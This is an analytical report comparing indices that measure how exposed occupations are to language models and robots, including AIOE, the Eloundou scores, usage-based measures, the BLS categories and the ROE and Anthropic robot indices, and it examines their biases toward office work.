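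AIOE best explains where workers use generative AI, although Felten and colleagues built it before ChatGPT and included games, images and music. Alpha, which counts only what a language model could do alone in 2023, explains almost none of the variation in use. These results support AIOE and gamma as rough guides to where workers use generative AI. They don't show whether either index is a good guide to AI as a whole, because the survey asked only about tools that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

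Gamma explains 44% of the variation in generative AI use across work activities, and alpha explains 6.5%. The relationship is much weaker for individual workers. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses generative AI at work, and AIOE or gamma explains about half of that. The activity explains 11% of the variation in individual use, and accounting for the person as well raises this to 44%. Some people use generative AI for nearly everything and others for nothing, which an index of occupations can't capture.

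### Where the scores miss

Clerical jobs had much lower adoption than the gamma scores predict. Adoption was 7.6% among receptionists, compared with a predicted 54%, 17% among medical secretaries, compared with 61%, and 18% among bank tellers, compared with 52%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills limit these workers' use of AI. If so, the exposure scores are right and adoption is slow. But the receptionists' figure also fits the suspicion that one-line task descriptions inflate the scores of face-to-face jobs. The survey can't separate slow adoption from inflated scores, and both probably play a part.

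In some hands-on jobs, adoption was instead higher than the scores predicted. Among repairers of industrial electronics, 73% used generative AI, compared with a predicted 34%. Among construction equipment operators, 61% said they used it, compared with a predicted 20%. The figure for equipment operators is hard to believe. The analysis included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, so a few careless answers from a paid panel could greatly change the rate for a small occupation. The repairers' figure is more plausible, since a chatbot can explain a fault code or find a passage in a manual.

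Some activities with low scores also had substantial use. Among workers who obtain formal documentation or authorisation, 46% used generative AI for it, though the score predicted 9%. For testing sites or materials for environmental hazards, the figures were 38% and 9%. Predictions this low imply that GPT-4 gave most of the tasks behind these activities a score of 0. Observed exposure would therefore count those tasks as 0, even if they appeared often in Claude's records.

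### Editing as a catch-all

Chat records and the survey disagree about what people use generative AI for. Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all AI use in the survey and compared it with its share of conversations on three platforms. The correlations were 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. The platforms also disagreed with one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. The largest activity in each source shows why:

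| Activity | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Direct organizational operations, activities or procedures | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 43.0% |

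Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or a legal filing. A classifier based only on the conversation can't identify what the editing is for. If a pharmacy technician asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to an insurer, the technician's O\*NET task is preparing insurance claims, but the conversation looks like editing. The classifier therefore counts it toward editors and the few other occupations whose O\*NET lists name editing as a task.

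Chat records therefore count the scattered writing of nurses, managers and technicians as exposure for jobs that O\*NET describes in terms of writing or computing. This tilt toward text occupations doesn't come from any rater's opinion of AI. One activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the squared disagreement between the survey and each platform. Merging the 332 activities into 37 broader groups raises the correlation with the survey to 0.54 for both Claude and ChatGPT, but only to 0.21 for Copilot.

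The survey also has a flaw: respondents could tick only activities on their occupation's list of ten, so a nurse who edits with ChatGPT every day could not report it. This is partly why editing has a share of just 0.1% in the survey. Bick and colleagues suggest that a list of basic activities, such as writing and searching, would fit chat records better than O\*NET's purposes do. Researchers would then need another source to link those activities to occupations.

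### Robots, cameras and AI inside other software

Chat records can show that a language model is useful for part of a job that scores low. If many repairers ask Claude about fault codes, their work is more open to language models than the ratings suggest. But a lack of conversations doesn't show that a chatbot is useless for a job. The workers may have no access to one, or they may have already lost the task, in which case, as Yin and Ogut point out, nobody is left to ask about it.

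Records of Claude conversations contain almost nothing about robots and machine vision, because a warehouse robot can move boxes, and a camera can reject cracked tablets on a production line, without anyone using Claude. The rise of radiologists on Anthropic's effective coverage measure reflects how well Claude handles the tasks in their job description. It doesn't reflect any scan-reading software that a hospital may have bought from another company.

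Anthropic's usage records cover only some of the software that has a language model inside it. They include businesses' requests to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which account for much of the customer service work in the records, but not requests from similar products built on competitors' models. Surveys can miss this use too, because people may not know that a product contains AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound, since someone who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may sincerely answer that they don't use generative AI.

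The chat is also an inconsistent unit to count. Anthropic has changed its methods because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out with little human input. The typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

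## Do the indices overweight text tasks?

Ratings and usage records both show office work as the most exposed. Language models may suit office work best, but the same pattern would appear if the scores mainly recorded whether a job happens at a desk. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores with job characteristics measured without reference to AI, such as how much manual skill a job needs or whether someone can do it from home.

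### How much of a score is cognitive content?

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared three exposure scores across 773 occupations with separate indices of the cognitive and manual ability each job needs.

| Correlation with | AIOE | Eloundou scores, rated by GPT-4 | Webb, AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| AIOE | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
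| Eloundou scores | 0.86 | 1 | −0.03 |

The correlations with manual ability are stronger still, at −0.91 for AIOE and −0.83 for the Eloundou scores. Based on the squared correlations, manual ability accounts for about 83% of the variation in AIOE and 69% in the Eloundou scores. Ranking jobs by how little manual ability they need would therefore reproduce most of both rankings, without any information about AI.

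Some of this follows from how the scores work, since physical abilities lower a job's AIOE and the Eloundou rubric treats handwork as unexposed. Rai adds that the scores contain little else. The AI applications behind AIOE range from strategy games to image recognition, yet a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across them, so nearly the same jobs score as exposed whichever application is used.

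Rai concludes that both scores largely measure cognitive content under another name. The correlations can't prove this, because language models do cognitive work, so even a perfect index of exposure to them would correlate strongly with cognitive content. Wages are a slightly better test. Both scores rise with pay, but they fall with pay once Rai controls for cognitive content, so the positive link between AI exposure and pay seems to mostly reflect the higher pay of cognitive work.

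Webb's patent score has only a weak relation to wages, but controlling for cognitive content doesn't reverse it. Rai attributes the difference to method, since the other two scores depend on human judgment of how AI relates to a job, while Webb matched words. This doesn't make Webb's score more accurate, and Rai notes that its validity is untested. AIOE explained far more of the differences in generative AI use in the survey by Bick and colleagues than Webb's score did, so a score can mostly reflect cognitive content and still be a good guide to where people use chatbots.

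Cognitive work is also much broader than text. An air traffic controller's job is highly cognitive but involves little writing. Rai's results show that AIOE and the Eloundou scores separate mental from manual work, but not that they favour writing over other kinds of mental work. Eloundou and colleagues' finding that writing and programming jobs score higher than similar jobs is better evidence on that point.

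### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, combined 21 O\*NET ratings into a burden score for 754 US occupations. A higher score means more hazards, harsher surroundings, more repetition and less say over one's own work. More exposed jobs had better conditions. Within the same broad family of occupations, a job one standard deviation higher on the Eloundou scores was 0.35 standard deviations lower on the burden score, and a job one standard deviation higher on AIOE was 0.53 standard deviations lower.

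Yu then controlled for how much climbing, kneeling, bending and standing a job involves. Among the 736 occupations with complete data, the Eloundou figure fell from 0.34 to 0.09. After further controls for wages and for the education and training a job requires, the 95% interval included zero. The AIOE figure fell too, to 0.19, but its interval excluded zero. So among equally physical jobs, the Eloundou scores are a weak guide to which have worse conditions. This fits Rai's finding that the scores are close to an inverted measure of manual work.

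When Yu split the "dull" ratings in two, the Eloundou scores had a clear negative relation to jobs with little discretion (−0.33), but only a weak one to repetitive or machine-paced jobs (−0.10, with an interval that included zero). Repetition therefore hardly matters on this language-model index, although Autor and Dorn treated repetitive handwork as the classic target of automation.

Yu also counted 286 occupations that have worse working conditions than the median and are in the lower half on both AIOE and the Eloundou scores. They hold 41 million jobs, 31.6% of employment in the sample, and include construction labourers, heavy truck drivers and housekeeping cleaners. People who promise that machines will take over unpleasant work often have these jobs in mind. Yu warns that low scores on these two indices don't prove that a job is safe from other kinds of automation.

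### Remote work and ordinary software

A job that can be done from home usually has inputs and outputs that pass through a computer, which comes close to the definition of a text task. Across 683 occupations, Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the Eloundou scores and the share of job adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

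The overlap between AI exposure and remote work matters when researchers use the scores to explain changes in jobs after 2022, because remote work and generative AI spread within a few years of each other and reached mostly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered either kind of exposure alone, an increase of two standard deviations was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero. Even a single yes-or-no variable for remote work made the AI effect statistically insignificant.

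They don't conclude that AI has no effect on work, since their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. Their simulations suggest that the AI scores would need implausibly large errors for a real AI effect to be misattributed to remote work, but they simulated only random errors. Yin and colleagues found that errors in these scores are not random, so this check is less reassuring than it looks.

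*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, interprets the same overlap differently. It argues that remote work broke up junior office jobs and put their routine tasks into a form that machines can read. If so, remote work is a step toward AI use, and controlling for it removes part of AI's effect. The exposure scores can't settle this dispute because they barely distinguish jobs that AI could change from jobs that became remote.

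Raters may also credit a language model with time that ordinary software already saves. For example, a rater who reads only "compute charges" may not consider that a pharmacy's existing system could already do this. Henseke and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking their raters to consider which tools people already use for each task and what generative AI would add. Their index still closely follows the scope for remote work.

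### An index based on Moravec's paradox

If the tilt toward office work comes from asking about one product, an index that doesn't mention any product might rank jobs differently. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to build one that would not depend on what AI can do at the moment. The starting point was Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as mathematics, is often easier to automate than work people find easy, such as walking or picking things up. Schaal scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four criteria:

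- **Performance variance.** How much do trained workers differ in how well they do the task? The theory is that large differences mark skills that evolution has had little time to perfect, and that machines can match these sooner.
- **Data abundance.** How many examples of the task exist in digital form?
- **Tacit knowledge.** How much does the task depend on experience that people can't easily put into words?
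- **Algorithmic efficiency gap.** How much better suited is the human brain to the task than a neural network, as with touch and movement?

Three language models gave each task 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, with 2 as the most automatable. The exposure of occupation $j$ is

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac14\,(PV_i + DA_i + TK_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the occupation's tasks and $w_i$ is twice as large for a core task as for any other. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores. Schaal takes this as a sign that AI ratings are robust, because the two prompts are completely different.

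The prompts also both favor digital work. Schaal's data criterion asks the models to consider text descriptions, code and documents, and its examples are debugging software for a 2 and adjusting machinery by feel for a 0. Under the algorithmic criterion, a task gets a 2 if a person can do it largely through a digital interface, and plumbing repairs get a 0. These two criteria also account for most of the overlap. When Schaal regressed each criterion on nine earlier measures, a one-point rise in the Eloundou score went with a rise of 1.06 in the algorithmic criterion and 0.74 in the data criterion, but less than 0.2 in each of the other two. The 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that office work would top any sensible ranking, since half of Schaal's index directly gives digital work higher scores.

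A rating error also affects pharmacy technicians, the report's running example. The occupation is among the five most exposed in Schaal's index, along with graphic designers and logistics analysts, and it caused the most disagreement among the three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest and least capable of them, gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title.

Schaal also reports a "non-positive relationship" with the indices from before language models and infers that the pattern of automation has changed. In the regression, the coefficients on AIOE, on Frey and Osborne's probabilities and on suitability for machine learning are all negative. But the regression includes the Eloundou scores, so the AIOE coefficient compares jobs that already have the same Eloundou score, and a negative sign there doesn't imply a negative correlation overall. For any three measures $x$,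 $y$ and $z$,

$$r_{xz} \ge r_{xy}\,r_{yz} - \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores, and Yu puts the correlation between those scores and AIOE at 0.83. If both figures hold for the same occupations, the correlation between Schaal's index and AIOE must be positive, at about 0.2 or higher. The change that Schaal describes is more plausible for Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which were high for many low-paid jobs.

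The older measures don't agree with one another either. Schaal puts the correlation between Webb's and Felten's measures at 0.31, and Rai puts it at 0.03. Schaal and Rai may have used different versions or samples, but both correlations are weak. Lund and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues that compared a decade of exposure scores and found them weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. Strong agreement appears mainly between indices that rely on judgments about cognitive work.

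*AI-OCI* (Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada, 2025) scores tasks without a judge. It represents the meanings of the O\*NET tasks and 338 descriptions of AI capabilities as lists of numbers, then scores each task by its similarity to the closest capability. The resulting index is also similar to AIOE and the Eloundou scores and differs from the older automation measures. But ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the capability descriptions, so the index still depends on how language models describe AI. Similar descriptions also show only that a task and a capability concern the same subject, not that a machine does the task well.

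### Does O\*NET divide office work more finely?

Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada gave every listed task the same weight, as many index builders do. Each occupation's score is an average, so listing more tasks for office jobs would not by itself favour them. If O\*NET listed thirty tasks for accountants and fifteen for roofers, neither group would gain an advantage. The number of tasks matters only for totals across the whole database, such as the share of all O\*NET tasks that AI could help with.

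What can bias an occupation's score is how the list divides up a single job. Suppose text tasks take up a share $\tau$ of working time, and the list has $n_T$ text tasks and $n_P$ others. Equal weights overstate text when

$$\frac{n_T}{n_T + n_P} > \tau$$

which happens exactly when the average text task on the list takes less time than the average other task. Whether this is more common in office jobs or manual jobs appears to be an open question.

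Estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that an occupation's listed tasks can differ widely in how long they take. For massage therapists, exposed tasks make up 44% of the weighted list but 16% of working time, so an unexposed task must take about four times as long as an exposed one with the same weight. For actuaries, exposed tasks make up 37% of the weighted list but 89% of working time, so an exposed task must take about fourteen times as long as an unexposed one with the same weight.

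With list weights, massage therapists look slightly more exposed than actuaries, but with time weights they look far less exposed. If these two jobs are typical, O\*NET's weights understate the difference in exposure between office and manual work, which is the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect, and correcting them would tilt the indices further toward office work. This might happen because one task, such as giving massages, fills most of the day in a manual job, while booking, record-keeping and ordering supplies are each listed separately. But two striking examples don't establish a pattern, and the researchers checked their time estimates only on office jobs.

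The British index by Henseke and colleagues avoids uneven task lists because workers in every job rated the same activities. The researchers also divided by each worker's total, so that a job would not score higher just because it had more essential tasks. However, the index weights activities by their importance, not by the time workers spend on them.

### How often do workers accept a model's answers?

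Even with perfect weights, an index would favour text if raters overestimated how well models do text tasks. Mertens and colleagues collected the best evidence on this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had GPT-4 identify the O\*NET tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, and 62.6% of tasks qualified. For about 6,600 of these, 41 models wrote answers to realistic examples, and people with experience in the job graded the answers without being told that AI had produced them.

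| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

The researchers call the differences in acceptance rates between job families meaningful, but they are small next to the differences in exposure scores. The share of tasks a model can complete in job family $f$ is roughly $A_f \times q_f$, where $A_f$ is the share of tasks that pass the screen and $q_f$ is the share of answers that workers accept. The highest acceptance rate in the study is only 1.4 times the lowest, so any gap between job families beyond that factor must come from $A_f$, the share of tasks a language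 model can attempt at all.

Suppose 90% of tasks in an office job family pass the screen, compared with 30% in a manual one. By that measure, the office family is three times as exposed. With acceptance rates of 55% for office tasks and 69% for manual tasks, the shares of tasks completed acceptably are 50% and 21%, a ratio of 2.4. An index that doesn't account for answer quality would somewhat exaggerate the tilt toward office work, but most of the tilt would remain after the correction.

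Acceptance is highest in the manual job families, and task length explains little of this. Construction examples take longer on average than legal ones but have a much higher acceptance rate. Across all jobs, acceptance is only 6.6 points lower for tasks ten times as long. The manual families probably have high rates because the researchers tested only work that a model could deliver as text. The 69% acceptance rate in maintenance covers written work, such as explaining a fault, and doesn't show whether a machine could do the repair.

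The indices seem most likely to over-credit legal work. It consists largely of reading and writing, which in theory suits a language model, yet its acceptance rate is the lowest of all 22 families. But that rate comes from only 600 ratings of about 120 examples, and answers were limited to 700 words, which may suit a repair note better than a contract. Lawyers may also be stricter raters than mechanics, and Lyu and Thompson, who used the same ratings, treat them as a target for AI judges to match, not as objective truth.

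The Eloundou test is also easier to pass than this one. A task passes if a model halves the time it takes, and a draft that needs corrections can do that. If a lawyer rejects a draft as it stands but can finish it in one hour instead of three, the task counts as exposed. The low acceptance rate is therefore better evidence that models can't yet do legal work unaided than that lawyers' exposure scores are too high.

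The averages also include models from as early as June 2023, so today's systems would do better everywhere. For 1.5-hour tasks, the acceptance rate of the leading models rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% by autumn 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, which suggests that the differences between families will persist as acceptance rates rise.

### Five sources and one kind of AI

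Faced with indices that each have flaws, BLS combined several of them in its exposure categories of August 2026. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce errors that differ from source to source. The five sources, however, mostly measure the same technology:

| Source | What it measures | AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE, by Felten and colleagues | How ten AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs | Games, images, language, speech, music |
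| Eloundou scores | Whether a language model could halve the time of each task | Language models |
| Scores by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang | The same question, put to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language models |
| Observed exposure, by Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude use on tasks with an Eloundou score of at least one half | Language models |
| Applicability scores, by Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot use across work activities | Language models |

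Three of the five sources are based on the Eloundou rubric, so they are not independent. AIOE is the only one that covers anything beyond chatbots and the software built on them, and Rai's results suggest that its range of applications makes little difference to the ranking.

BLS measured theoretical exposure as the median percentile rank across the first three sources, and current evidence as the median across the two usage-based sources. A clustering algorithm then used those two numbers to sort 831 occupations into the four categories. An occupation's percentile is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score, so every occupation with no recorded Claude coverage ranks 0 on that source.

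Suppose each source $k$ measures an occupation's exposure to language models, $L_o$, with some error of its own:

$$s_{o,k} = L_o + e_{o,k}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{o,k} = L_o + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{o,k}$$

As BLS adds sources, independent errors cancel out and the average approaches $L_o$. No term includes exposure to robots, driverless vehicles or cameras, so adding more such sources wouldn't capture it. The combined score becomes a more precise measure of exposure to language models, but reading it as exposure to AI in general is still just as wrong.

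Using medians makes the problem harder to repair, because a median is little affected by outliers. Suppose a truck driver has theoretical ranks of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, which give a median of 0.20. If BLS added a fourth source that covered driverless trucks and ranked the driver at 0.95, the median would rise only to 0.25, while the mean would rise from 0.22 to 0.40. Adding ROE, the robot index, would also have little effect on the median, because it ranks job families in roughly the opposite order to the language-model scores and would be an outlier among them.

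Combining indices works better when they cover different things. According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and colleagues found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five, including Frey and Osborne's, explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk across occupations. The combination weighted each score by how informative it was, so a score that disagreed with the others could still contribute.

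BLS considered image and video generation as well as language models in the research behind its ten-year employment projections. The public table for people planning careers has a narrower scope.

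## Which jobs are exposed to robots and computer vision?

Two groups of researchers published exposure indices for robots in the autumn of 2026. One index relates robot capabilities to the abilities a job needs, and the other rates whether existing robots can do each of the job's tasks. Both give high scores to drivers and warehouse workers, who rank near the bottom of the language-model indices. Their scores for dentists and bank tellers conflict. Cost estimates published with the second index suggest that robots can do very little of the exposed work more cheaply than people.

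### Robot capabilities and human abilities

Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE) comes from *How exposed is work to robotics?*, a working paper by Sebastian Sartor, Robert Seamans and Neil Thompson. Seamans also helped to create AIOE, and ROE follows the same steps with robots in place of AI applications. Sartor and his co-authors wanted a forward-looking measure because patents and counts of installed machines mostly reflect robots programmed for repetitive factory work, whereas developers of "physical AI" hope to build robots that can handle new tasks, objects and places.

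AIOE started from a ready-made list of AI applications, but the ROE researchers had to build a list for robots. They had Google's Gemini extract the categories of robot capability used in 78 academic, industry and standards documents, then merge the overlapping terms. This gave 16 capabilities in eight domains:

| Domain | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping; fine in-hand movement; tool use; handling soft or unpredictable objects |
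| Locomotion | Moving over ground; moving through air or water |
| Navigation | Mapping and locating itself; planning a path |
| Perception | Vision and environmental sensing; touch and force sensing |
| Cognition | Reasoning about tasks |
| Interaction with people | Communication; physical help and collaboration |
| Group behaviour | Coordination among robots |
| Autonomy | Monitoring and repairing itself; carrying out a mission independently |

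A small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The prompt told it to assume that the robot had the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and whether today's robots match people. For each of the 832 pairs, the model answered five times in each of four roles: robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and workplace safety inspector. The average of the 20 ratings, divided by four, is the relatedness $X_{ca}$ of capability $c$ to ability $a$. The score of occupation $o$ is then

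$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} X_{ca}, \qquad ROE_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{IM_{oa}}{5}\cdot\frac{LV_{oa}}{7}$$

where the weights combine O\*NET's importance ($IM$) and level ($LV$) ratings as AIOE does. The researchers likewise rescaled the scores of 774 occupations so that they average zero.

Manual dexterity has an $R_a$ of 7.00, while written expression has only 0.31. A hypothetical job that needed just these two abilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, would score (0.6 × 7.00 + 0.2 × 0.31) / 0.8, or about 5.3 before rescaling. With the weights swapped, it would score about 2.0. Spatial orientation, the ability to know where you are in relation to your surroundings, has the highest $R_a$, at 11.75.

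### Pile drivers and professors

The five occupations with the highest ROE are pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators, hand sewers, logging equipment operators and textile pressers. Heavy truck drivers rank seventh and airline pilots fourteenth. Nearly all of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are college teachers, and teachers of foreign languages and literature have the lowest score of all. Telemarketers, who topped Frey and Osborne's list of automatable jobs, are third from the bottom. Bus drivers, who had the lowest score on Autor and Dorn's routine-task index, are in the top 20.

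Across the 22 broad job families, the ROE ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking on the language-modelling version of AIOE, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

| Job family | US workers (millions) | ROE | AIOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 9.2 | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
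| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Legal | 1.3 | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | −1.45 | 1.02 |

The reversal is weaker in the middle of the table. On both indices, personal care workers are slightly below average and healthcare practitioners are close to average.

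ROE falls as pay rises, but the relationship is fairly loose (rank correlation −0.42). Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 equal groups by pay, and ROE averaged only 0.23 in the lowest-paid group, compared with −0.65 in the highest-paid. Many low-paid jobs are in food service and personal care, where robot exposure is close to average. ROE is more closely related to education, falling from 0.85 among jobs that require the least to −1.22 among those that require the most (rank correlation −0.71). The correlation is even stronger with the share of a job's abilities that are creative (−0.85). ROE is highest in occupations with few women.

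The researchers also averaged the scores by industry. Only 18% of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43% in industries with high AI exposure. "High" means at least half a standard deviation above the average industry, with every industry counted equally regardless of how many people it employs. The industries most exposed to robots, such as logging and coal mining, are often small, while schools and hospitals employ many people and score low on robot exposure. So the percentages reflect where workers are concentrated and don't show that AI can do more than twice as much work as robots.

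Robot exposure also follows a different regional pattern from AI exposure. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low robot exposure and 58% are in industries with high AI exposure. Excluding the smallest states, the share of workers in industries with high robot exposure ranges from 7% in Washington, D.C. to 23% in Indiana and 24% in Kentucky. A government that used only AI exposure to decide where to place retraining centres would therefore put too few in states where many people make or move goods.

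### How much of ROE is about robots?

Any two of the four rater roles gave occupation rankings with a correlation above 0.998. But one model played all four roles, so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Henseke and colleagues found that switching models changes a ranking more than rerunning the same model does.

A second model, Qwen3-14B, is a better check. Its ratings of individual pairs correlated at 0.81 with the originals, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98. In the survey of seven people, human and model ratings of 50 pairs correlated at 0.76, although people rated 82% of the pairs higher than the model did. These checks support the ranking of occupations more than the level of any score.

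Another test shows why the order is so stable. The researchers built a version of ROE without any information about robots, giving a relatedness of 1 to each of O\*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities (the latter include dexterity and reaction time) and 0 to the rest. Its rank correlation with the real index was 0.93. ROE therefore mostly separates physical from mental work. Rai found the same for AIOE, which gives mental work the higher scores.

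This also makes the −0.93 correlation between ROE and AIOE less surprising. Both formulas divide by the total weight of a job's abilities, so a job with a larger share of physical abilities must have a smaller share of the others. If raters link robots mainly with physical abilities and language models mainly with cognitive ones, the two scores will move in opposite directions regardless of what either technology can do. The correlation is good evidence that a low AIOE does not imply low exposure to robots, but weak evidence about how well robots or language models perform.

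Adding the robot information changes some scores. Pilots and air traffic controllers score higher than they do without it, because their work depends on spatial orientation and depth perception. Dancers and fitness trainers score lower, because the model rated robots as having little connection to stamina.

Like O\*NET's task lists, the capability list gives more weight to whatever it divides more finely, so manipulation, with four entries, counts more than cognition, with one. Leaving out all four manipulation capabilities moves the average occupation by 11.6 percentile points, while leaving out any single capability moves it by at most 2.5. When the researchers averaged within each domain so that each domain counted once, the new occupation ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the original. The uneven list is a flaw in principle but does little harm here.

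Sartor and colleagues say that ROE gives a ranking, not an absolute level of exposure, and that is the safer reading. Elsewhere they call it an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. That description fits the prompt's generous assumptions, but a score with an average of zero can't be an upper bound.

### What existing robots can do

Estimating how much work robots can do requires judging tasks against real machines. In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, who also worked on observed exposure, did this for robots demonstrated by September 2026. They define a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), this definition includes an automatic car wash but excludes a surgical system that a doctor controls remotely.

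The definition works for measuring what machines can do by themselves. But exposure also covers technology that speeds people up, and an index of autonomous machines leaves out much of that. Jacobs's *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* instead presents an index of how feasible it is to introduce collaborative robots, which work alongside people, into different kinds of work.

Anthropic rated physical tasks by the kind of place in which a robot can do them. Its own labels for the classes look like the Eloundou classes E0 to E3 but have a different meaning, so "robot levels" is a clearer name:

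| Robot level | Where a robot can do the task | Example of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere yet | None |
| 1 | Only in a space designed for robots | Factory assembly line |
| 2 | Also in a fairly orderly workplace | Warehouse |
| 3 | Also where conditions are unpredictable | City street |

An occupation's score is the average level of its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. The analysis covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, according to the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work at level 1 or above, which is 34% of all working hours.

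About two-thirds of the 34% is at level 1, in spaces built for robots, according to Palihapitiya (2026) in *Physical AI*, an investor's newsletter that summarises Anthropic's estimates. That leaves roughly 11% of all working hours, or a quarter of physical work, that robots can do in places not designed for them. Robots can do three-quarters of physical work only if employers are willing to rebuild the workplace.

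Taxi drivers and warehouse packers are among the most exposed, and nurses and general repairers among the least. Robots can do little of a nurse's or repairer's work even in a highly controlled setting. As with ROE, exposure on the index is higher among men and among people with less education and lower pay.

The ratings have the same weakness as other scores from a single model. The Japanese technology writer 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to analyse jobs and estimate working time, robot ability and cost, sometimes inferring a robot's ability from similar tasks. A robot that has packed one kind of box in a demonstration may fail with another, so such inference seems more likely to overstate ability than understate it.

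### Robots and language models together

Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can affect about 80% of working time, so an index that covers only language models misses a large part of AI exposure. By subtraction, language models alone account for at least 46% of working time, and robots may add as much as 34%. Anthropic reports that robots do work that language models can't, so the overlap is probably small.

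The other 20% of working hours need either close contact with people or physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that today's robots can't do takes up about 12% of all hours, so at least 8% must be non-physical work that isn't exposed, presumably mostly interpersonal.

The 80% includes all the level 1 work. If employers didn't change their workplaces, the combined figure could fall as low as 57%, because about 23% of hours are exposed to robots only in spaces built for them.

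General AI models that take in text and images have also begun to control robots, although they were not built specifically for that. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent experiments in which OpenAI's Astra beat specialised robot-control models at handling objects. As such models improve, a task could move from robot level 0 to level 1 without any change in hardware.

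Language models that perform well in text don't necessarily perform well when controlling robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the results are a good reason not to estimate what a robot can do from what its language model can write.

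### The cost of a robot's work

Anthropic then compared the yearly cost of a robot with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work. According to 中村, the robot's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. On this basis, robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks by working time, which is less than a hundredth of the work they can do.

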